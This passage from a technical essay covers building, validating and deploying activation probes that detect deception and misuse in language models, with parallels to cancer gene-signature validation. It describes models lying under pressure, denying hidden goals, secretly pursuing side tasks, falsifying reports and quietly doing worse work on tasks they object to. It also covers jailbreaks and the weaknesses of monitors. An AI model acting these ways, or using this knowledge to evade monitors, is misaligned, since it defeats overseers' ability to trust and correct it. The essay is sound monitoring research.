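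Specialising also leaves fewer examples for each detector. Kim's eight datasets had 1,103 receptor-positive patients and 271 receptor-negative ones. At that ratio, a study would have to recruit about 250 patients to get 200 receptor-positive ones, and about 1,000 to get 200 receptor-negative ones. Kim had too few receptor-negative patients to attempt a signature for them, and the seven immune genes came from three pooled cohorts with only 186. The error for all patients fell to 34.7% with 500 training patients and a different classifier, so collecting more data may help as much as specialising.

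### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested specialised deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They took 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including bluffing, concealment, evasion and overt lies, and wrote a pair of prompts for each. The deceptive prompt for partial truth, for instance, is "Share only part of the truth while omitting important details." They trained one probe for each pair, using the same set of facts every time, and tested all the probes on ten deception datasets.

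| Probe | Labels used to choose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | None | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 150 transcripts from three of the ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset | The test labels of that dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit because the researchers picked each winner after seeing its test score, and the highest of 16 scores is partly luck. If all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 and independent errors, the highest score on 200 balanced transcripts would average about 0.77. Many of the real probes resemble each other, so luck adds less than this, but it could still explain part of the gap between 0.721 and 0.797. The comparison also disadvantages the single probe, because its validation transcripts included none from MASK, which supplied five of the ten datasets.

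The gains were also uneven. On one part of MASK, where models lie about known facts under pressure, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from the standard probe's 0.374 to 0.697. This dataset accounts for three tenths of the average gain over the standard probe. On Convincing Game, where the standard probe already scored 0.984, the best specialised probe added 0.001.

To see how much of the result was luck, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and ranked all 16 probes on each half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of the splits, compared with 6% by chance, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.69. The differences between probes are therefore mostly real. But on the part of MASK where models repeat an earlier lie, the correlation was only 0.20, so the apparent gain there, from 0.565 to 0.727, is less reliable.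 Both halves also come from the same dataset, so the test doesn't show that the best probe would also be best on a new dataset of the same type.

In a second check, which fixed the type in advance, the researchers generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types and tested the matching probe on it. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12. This moderately supports specialising, but for the other 8 types, at least three other probes did better than the matching one. Many of the probes did well on some of the easier types, such as evasion and forgery, which suggests that they partly detect something common to several types.

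In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead trained a single probe on the varied prompts and compared it with the standard probe on about 5,000 responses, using 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) was 0.81 for the varied probe and 0.84 for the standard one. The varied probe did worse on 19 models, including Gemma 2 9B, and better on 10, so adding more types of prompt does not by itself make a better general detector.

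### How one detector can also work

Other results favour a single detector. A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on one domain (see the section on collecting data). *Telling FIBS* uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood. Its best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting agents that secretly pursued a side task, although its training data didn't include that setting. Performance was still improving at the full size of the dataset.

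These findings are compatible with those of Natarajan and colleagues because the two groups mean different things by "one detector". Natarajan and colleagues trained their best single probe on one contrast between two prompts, while Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on labelled examples from every domain in its test. Training on one type yields a mixture of general and narrow directions that may fail on other types, while training on many types favours the general ones.

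*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pooling works for a type that is missing from the training data. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on one of six datasets averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five. Probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Pooling closed about half the gap between 0.732 and 0.983, although some of the improvement may come from having more examples.

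The broad probe in *Telling FIBS* is also more specialised than it seems. It targets only statements that the model believes to be false, not misleading truths, so it would miss some evasion and partial truth. The researchers also ask the model a question after each step and apply the probe to the answer. In one of their two agent settings, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms in long episodes, so they still adapted their single detector to the threat when using it.

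Harm detection may need both a general detector and detectors for specific categories. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a direction for each of 11 categories of harm and removed the part that lay along a general harm direction. Steering three models with what remained of the hate and adult content directions made them much more likely to call a harmless request harmful. What remained of the fraud and malware directions had little effect. A general detector might therefore be enough for some categories but miss useful information about others. However, Park and colleagues tested steering, and detection may not follow the same pattern.

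### The false-alarm cost of several detectors

Doctors can test for the oestrogen receptor before they choose a signature. The 76-gene Rotterdam signature works this way, with 60 genes for receptor-positive tumours and 16 for the rest. Each patient is scored on only one set of genes, so the other set doesn't give her a second chance of a false alarm. The type of deception in a transcript usually isn't known until some has been detected, so a monitor has to run every detector on every transcript, and each detector adds a chance of a false alarm.

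If m independent detectors each flag a share p of honest transcripts, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If ten detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 9.6% of honest transcripts (1 − 0.99¹⁰). On a million honest transcripts a day, reviewers would get about 96,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 from a single detector with the same rate.

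Real detectors often raise false alarms on the same transcripts, which lowers the combined rate. If the ten scores are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.85, as in the most tightly correlated group of probes that Natarajan and colleagues found, the combined rate is about 3.4%. At 0.53, the average in another of their groups, it is about 6.4%. Those correlations cover honest and deceptive transcripts together, so a builder should count the combined false alarms directly on honest traffic. Dividing the permitted rate equally among the detectors always keeps the combined rate within the limit, because the combined rate cannot exceed the sum of the individual ones.

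Stricter thresholds miss more lies, but so can using a single detector for all types. Suppose there are ten types of lie, and each raises one activation by 3 standard deviations of its noise. If all ten raise the same activation, one probe on that activation can detect every type. If each type raises a different activation and the noise is independent, a joint linear probe has to add up all ten. The noise in the sum is √10 times as large as in one activation, so a lie is only 3 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.95 standard deviations above the honest average.

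| Detector | False alarms | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| One probe, all types on the same activation | 1% | 75% |
| One joint linear probe, each type on its own activation | 1% | 8% |
| Ten specialised probes at 1% each | 9.6% | 77% |
| Ten specialised probes at 0.1% each | 1% | 47% |

Ten strict specialists are far better than one linear probe when the types have nothing in common, but they use up the allowed false alarms for no benefit when the types share a direction. Real types of deception probably lie between these extremes. A more flexible probe can also respond to any one of several signals without adding them all up. In *Telling FIBS*, the two probes that combine information across many tokens scored 0.98 on one large model, while an average of simple linear probes scored 0.89.

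Adding the scores of specialised detectors does not solve the problem. Al Zami and colleagues added the scores of a direction from role-play and one that tracks whether the model knows an answer. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the role-play direction alone caught 47% of lies and the sum caught 38%. The second direction caught only 21% by itself, so on most lies it probably added more noise than signal.

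### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on which threats the builder can name, how many examples of each are available and how many false alarms reviewers can handle. No study has tested the following rule as a whole, and its numbers are rough.

1. Train one broad detector on every relevant type with usable labels. If nobody can say which types of deception to expect, stop there, because a specialist needs a known target.
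2. Consider a specialist only for a type that matters by itself and has a few hundred independent scenarios, with more set aside for testing. Leave rarer types to the broad detector.
3. Merge specialists whose scores are nearly the same. The 16 types of Natarajan and colleagues formed only four groups.
4. Where the setting is visible in advance, use it as doctors use the receptor test. A detector for sabotaged code need not run on conversations about cooking.
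5. Fix the total false-alarm rate, divide it among the remaining detectors, and keep a specialist only if the whole set catches more at that total.

Step 2 rules out many detectors with high reported accuracy. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high held-out accuracy for probes on 55 kinds of harm. But each probe had only ten harmful prompts, and a tenth of the data went to testing, which leaves about one harmful test prompt per probe.

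At the other extreme, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a detector for cyber misuse alone on over a million labelled passages. A separate detector makes sense here because distinguishing between defending a system and attacking it requires its own detailed policy. The detector caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless transcripts. False alarms would add up if many harms each had their own detector. Ten independent detectors that each flagged 5% of such transcripts would together flag about 40% of them.

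Step 5 requires counting the transcripts each option catches. Suppose a broad detector catches 60 of 100 sabotage transcripts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 52 at 0.5%. Adding a sabotage specialist that uses the other 0.5% is worthwhile if it catches 15 of the transcripts the broad detector now misses, for a total of 67. If it catches only 5, the total is 57, which is fewer than the 60 the broad detector catches alone. The builder should make the same count for the other types, because the broad detector's stricter threshold affects them too.

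## Validating, locking and rechecking a detector

Accuracy on the builder's own data is only a first estimate. Cancer researchers came to test signatures in stages. They repeatedly split the original patient data, try the signature on patients from elsewhere, lock every detail of the decision rule, and finally run a trial in which the rule determines treatment. Each stage can expose faults that the earlier ones miss.

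### Repeated splits

A single split into training and test patients can give a lucky result. In *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (2005), Michiels, Koscielny and Hill instead used 500 random splits for each size of training set, with data from the seven largest published studies. In each split, they picked the 50 genes most correlated with outcome among the training patients, then used those genes to classify the remaining patients. In five of the seven studies, the signatures did no better than chance. With training sets as large as the one in van 't Veer's study, only 14 of that study's 70 published genes appeared in more than half of the 500 signatures.

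The verdict on the five studies may be slightly harsh, because Michiels and colleagues judged each study by the range of error rates across splits, and that range is wide when the test sets are small. In *Interpretation of Genomic Data*, Simon prefers to shuffle the outcomes, repeat the whole procedure and count how often it does as well by chance. He also points out that repeated splits only work for a fully automatic procedure, because a person can't make the same judgement calls 500 times.

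The whole analysis, including the selection of genes, has to be redone from scratch for each split. In a study of 100 patients and 5,852 genes with no real signal, the 70 genes most strongly correlated with the outcome would all have correlations stronger than about 0.25 by chance. A researcher who picks those genes first and splits the patients afterwards will see good accuracy on the test patients, because the selection used their data. Simon calls this practice completely invalid. He and a colleague, Dupuy, reviewed papers linking gene expression to cancer outcome and found that half had at least one error serious enough to put their conclusions in doubt.

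The builder of a detector should choose the layer, tokens, penalty and features using only the training data in each split. The builder should also divide the data by framing and report results for the worst splits as well as the average.

### Tests on data from elsewhere

Splitting one dataset can't reveal a fault that affects all of it. Simon contrasts splitting with testing on patients from other centres, whose samples are collected and measured under ordinary conditions.

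The largest exercise of this kind was MAQC-II, the second phase of a microarray quality project led by the US Food and Drug Administration, which reported in 2010. Its 36 teams built more than 30,000 models from six datasets to predict 13 outcomes, including organ damage in rodents and survival in several human cancers. The teams committed to their models before they saw the validation data. Four of the outcomes were controls. Two were the patients' sex, which any sound method should predict, and two were random labels, which should be impossible to predict. Performance depended mostly on which outcome was being predicted and on the team's skill, and different methods often did about equally well.

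Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is a comparable outside test for detector builders. It has 72,863 honest and lying responses in seven datasets, from four open models and versions of them trained to lie. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. In the hardest dataset, users state a harmful purpose and ask whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model denies knowing an answer it has shown it knows.

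Al Zami and colleagues report that the benchmark's own probe, built much like the standard recipe, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset with Llama-3.3-70B. Reading the middle layer instead raised the AUROC to 0.936. The lies now usually scored higher than the honest answers in the same dataset, but none of the 139 lies reached the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916, only slightly below the improved probe's.

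More training data of one type doesn't solve the problem of detecting other types of lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes on lies from Liars' Bench that a system prompt had requested. With full access to the model's layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on that type of lie and 0.67 on others. Performance on the other types held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined slightly, while performance on the original type kept rising. A builder who tested only on the original type would have missed the decline.

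The best evidence that a detector can pass an outside test comes from *Telling FIBS*. Cooney and colleagues had shown that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on those models hard to interpret, whether good or bad. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning, and probes were poor at catching the ones that denied a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* tested a probe trained on its own, much broader data in this setting. Two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. With a threshold set beforehand on the type of data it was trained on, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

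That comparison could partly reflect other differences between the two models. This is less of a concern because the probe also distinguished transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The probe seems to differ from the failures above mainly in its broad training data, though it was also far more flexible than a linear probe.

In July 2026 the field held a competition similar to MAQC-II, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). Nine independent teams made the datasets, and competitors submitted code that the organisers ran on hidden test data. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that led the competition for most of the month, describes two validation sets, one much harder than the other. A language model that only read the transcripts averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the easier set. On the harder set it scored between 0.53 and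 0.61, and the baseline probes scored between 0.46 and 0.71.

EleutherAI built around 290 detectors and could submit a new one every half hour. Near the top of the leaderboard, submissions whose scores differed by a few thousandths could behave very differently on unfamiliar lies, so the group assembled 28 more test sets. Each of the five linear probes it checked did well on some of these sets but ranked lies below honest answers on at least one. The group's final entry relied mainly on a language model's reading of the transcript and used a linear probe only when the transcript contained tool use and no checkable claims.

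### Locking the rule

An outside test loses its value once the builder adjusts the detector to do better on it. The best-known example of what can go wrong when a rule isn't locked comes from Duke University. In *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* (2006), Potti, Nevins and colleagues reported that gene expression in laboratory cell lines could predict which drugs would work on a patient's tumour. Duke then began three clinical trials that used such signatures to choose patients' chemotherapy.

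Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the results from the published data. The methods were so poorly documented that the two statisticians had to work out by trial and error what the Duke team had done, as they describe in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009). Several gene lists were off by one row, so they named the gene next to each intended one. Some "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were swapped, which would steer patients towards the drugs least likely to help them. One test set of 122 samples contained only 84 distinct samples, and some of the repeated ones were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

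Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after a review and ended them in 2010. Journals retracted the main papers, and in 2015 a federal investigation found that Potti had included false data in his research. Most of the errors that Baggerly and Coombes found were simple, however, and all of them could happen by accident in detector work. Some software counts a model's input embeddings as layer 0 and some doesn't, so a probe can easily read the wrong layer. Reversed labels turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, and copied scenarios inflate test results.

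The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, responded with *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which separated developing a test from evaluating it on patients. Before evaluation, researchers must confirm the test on separate samples and fully specify it, including every step of the computation. They may not change it afterwards, and if they do, they must validate it again as a new test. The Institute also asked researchers to release their data and code.

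A list of genes doesn't meet this standard. Simon's definition of a complete classifier also includes the formula, the weights and the threshold. For an activation detector, the locked file should record:

- the exact version of the language model, and the numerical precision at which it runs
- the layer, and how the software numbers layers
- the tokens the detector reads, and what it does with very long transcripts
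- the means and standard deviations used for rescaling, and the SAE dictionary if there is one
- the weights, the constant and the threshold
- the kinds of transcript it is meant to judge, and what happens when it flags one

A builder can publish a hash of this file before the final test. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so a reviewer can later confirm that nobody altered the detector.

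Al Zami and colleagues tested their detectors on datasets from *Aletheia's Quest*. They fixed their plan before reading any test data, then scored their main detector on the eight test sets they could run. It averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30. One of its two components alone scored 0.705, and 0.799 when also given the model's reasoning. An ordinary probe trained on paired prompts scored 0.784. Without a fixed plan, they could have presented 0.799, equivalent to third place, as the result.

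### Trials in use

A locked test can predict accurately and still be useless, for instance if doctors would give every patient the same treatment anyway. Simon cites a count of 939 articles on prognostic factors in breast cancer over 20 years, yet only three factors came into wide use.

MINDACT, the main trial of the 70-gene signature, assessed 6,693 women with both the signature and a standard clinical calculator, and randomised only the 2,142 for whom the two disagreed. Randomising every patient to treatment guided by either the signature or ordinary rules would have required a much larger trial, because most patients would have received the same treatment either way. The most important group was the 1,550 women with high clinical but low genomic risk. Among those assigned to no chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive without distant metastases after five years. The lower confidence limit was 92.5%,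 just above the 92% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Women in the same group who were assigned chemotherapy did about 1.5 percentage points better. The trial was not designed to show whether a difference that small was real, but it gave doctors and patients an estimate of the benefit to weigh against the harm of chemotherapy, which no accuracy figure had done.

TAILORx randomised 6,711 women with a mid-range Oncotype DX score to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. After nine years, 84.3% of the chemotherapy group and 83.3% of the other group were alive and free of invasive disease, a difference within the trial's non-inferiority margin. Some women aged 50 or under seemed to benefit from chemotherapy, so even this successful trial did not support the same treatment rule for all of these women.

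The equivalent for a detector is to run it silently on live traffic before it can block anything. Builders can borrow MINDACT's design to compare a new monitor with an old one. Suppose each monitor flags 5,000 of the same million conversations, and 4,000 of those are flagged by both. Only the 2,000 conversations that just one monitor flagged can affect which monitor catches more deception. If reviewers find 30 deceptive cases among those flagged only by the new monitor and 12 among those flagged only by the old one, the new monitor catches 18 more.

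Builders can't easily use live traffic to estimate how many cases both monitors miss. If 10 deceptive conversations remain among the 994,000 that neither monitor flagged, a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average. Builders therefore have to plant known cases, which may be too easy to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models, but over 90% of the deceptive responses in the test data came from models instructed to deceive. On the few that arose without instruction, the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72.

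### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are deceptive, and its detector catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones. Only 0.9% of its alarms are correct, or about one in 112. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of conversations that are deceptive, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be correct here, f would have to fall to about 0.009%. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low takes about 33,000 independent honest conversations without a single false alarm.

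How much a second check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a probe correctly flags 90 conversations and wrongly flags about 10,000, and a language model then reads them all. If the model confirms 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false alarms, reviewers receive 81 true cases and about 500 false ones, so 14% of the conversations they receive are true cases. If the same innocent role-plays trigger false alarms in both the probe and the model, and the model confirms half of the probe's false alarms, the share falls to 1.6%.

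AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the work of Gemini agents through another model and trained probes on its activations. The probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. Those percentages are consistent with 21 and 7 out of 37 runs, and if the test set was that small, both are very uncertain.

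The false-alarm rate in that study is also per turn, while the detection rate is per run. A harmless run of 50 turns has 50 chances of a false alarm. If the alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 40% of such runs. Reviewers should check that both rates use the unit the service will act on.

Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chooses the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the share of attacks missed. Because these weights apply to rates, how much one missed attack counts relative to one false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one in 100 were an attack, it would count as much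 as about 10. Builders should work out this ratio for their own setting before adopting anyone else's weights.

### Probes in service

The probes that laboratories have described using in their products look for misuse by users, which is easier to label than deception by the model. Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The team trained probes on short prompts and set thresholds on validation data that differed from the test data. For instance, the ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, while none of those in the validation set were. The table shows some of the test results.

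| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | New jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The long prompts surround a harmful request with computer code, and similar harmless prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. Averaging over a text that long leaves almost no trace of a short request. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. A builder who tested only short prompts would have seen little difference between the attention probe and the selected one.

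The team trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starts and kept the copy that did best on validation data, so this step did not use the test data. But the team settled on the selected design after comparing designs on test data, so the results in that row are probably a little optimistic. No classifier was reliable against the new jailbreaks, and the team says its methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

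Once deployed, a probe works best as a first filter. It allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against jailbreaks. In its *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), classifiers that need little compute, including linear probes, screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. Even if every refusal were a mistake, that would be 500 false refusals, compared with the 9,999 false alarms in the example above.

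Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI, which develops open models, built a probe that can raise an alarm while the model is still writing. They labelled each part of a conversation separately so that the probe could flag a harmful request without also flagging the refusal that follows. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed the service by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When they replayed recorded attacks on their model, the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, so the service would have to hold back the text until then to get the same result. The attackers had adapted to the model but not to the probe, and might have found ways around the probe if they had faced it.

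### When the model changes

The model that a detector monitors can change after the detector is locked. A small shift in activations can ruin a threshold without affecting AUROC. Suppose the scores of honest conversations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises all scores by 0.5, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 34,000 per million honest conversations.

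Further training can also change how a model represents lying. When Ying and colleagues moved from base to chat models, their truth probes' AUROC on sycophantic lies fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and to 0.59 in the 8-billion one. They appear to have fitted new probes for each version, so the drop shows that the same method can produce a worse detector on a further-trained model, not that an existing probe gets worse after further training.

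A method for building a detector may work on some models and fail on another. Al Zami and colleagues used the same code to build a direction from role-play in four models. The direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset in Llama, Mistral and Gemma (by 0.09 to 0.18), but worse in Qwen (by 0.11). They suspected that Qwen had played the roles badly, but getting Qwen to stay in character far more often hardly changed the result.

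Updating a model doesn't always damage its detector, but a builder can only tell by checking. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, researchers refitted a probe to a model after further training and found no meaningful difference from the original detector.

A new model may also deceive in ways that its predecessor did not. For example, it might deliberately do worse work on tasks it objects to without saying so. A test set collected from the old model would contain no examples of this behaviour, so a detector could pass the test and still miss it. Builders can look for this behaviour without a detector by giving each new model matched tasks under two descriptions, one that it might object to and one that it has no reason to object to, and comparing the quality of the work.

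How much to recheck depends on what has changed. The following minimums are a judgement based on these cases, not a tested standard.

| Change | Recheck |
|---|---|
| New system prompt, tools or users | The flag rate on harmless traffic, and a sample of alarms read by hand |
| New serving software or numerical precision | Scores on a fixed set of reference transcripts |
| Further training of the same model | The reference transcripts, the full labelled test and the threshold |
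| A new model | A new detector, every stage of validation, and a search for kinds of deception that the old model did not show |

### A checklist for reviewers

An outside reviewer may not need access to the whole model. In Goyal and colleagues' tests on a familiar type of lie, 100 transcripts with activations from one layer gave an average AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts without activations gave 0.90. Extra layers added almost nothing on average. A reviewer with that much access, the locked file and the test transcripts can check most of the following.

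1. Does the builder define the behaviour precisely, and would a second grader apply the definition in the same way? If graders often disagree, the accuracy figures mean little.
2. Did the builder repeat every choice inside each split, with whole framings held out? If the features or the layer came from the full dataset, disregard the internal results.
3. Did somebody else build at least one of the test sets? Look at the worst result as well as the average, and treat any AUROC clearly below 0.5 as a failure to explain.
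4. Does the detector beat random and trivial controls on the same transcripts?
5. Do the deceptive test cases include some that no prompt asked for? If so, ask for their results separately.
6. Did the builder lock the complete file before the final test, and does the hash match? If anything changed afterwards, ask for a new test on fresh data.
7. Can you reproduce the scores of ten transcripts from the file alone? Check the layer numbering, the direction of the labels and any duplicates between training and test data.
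8. What are the detection and false-alarm rates at the locked threshold, in the unit that the service acts on?
9. How many true and false alarms a day does that imply, at both a high and a low guess for how common deception is? Compare the total with the number that reviewers can read.
10. Do the tests include the longest transcripts that the service allows, several turns of conversation, and attackers who know about the detector?
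11. Has the detector run silently on live traffic, and has anyone read the cases on which it disagreed with the existing monitor?
12. Which changes to the model or the service trigger a recheck, who carries it out, and who can switch the detector off if it fails?
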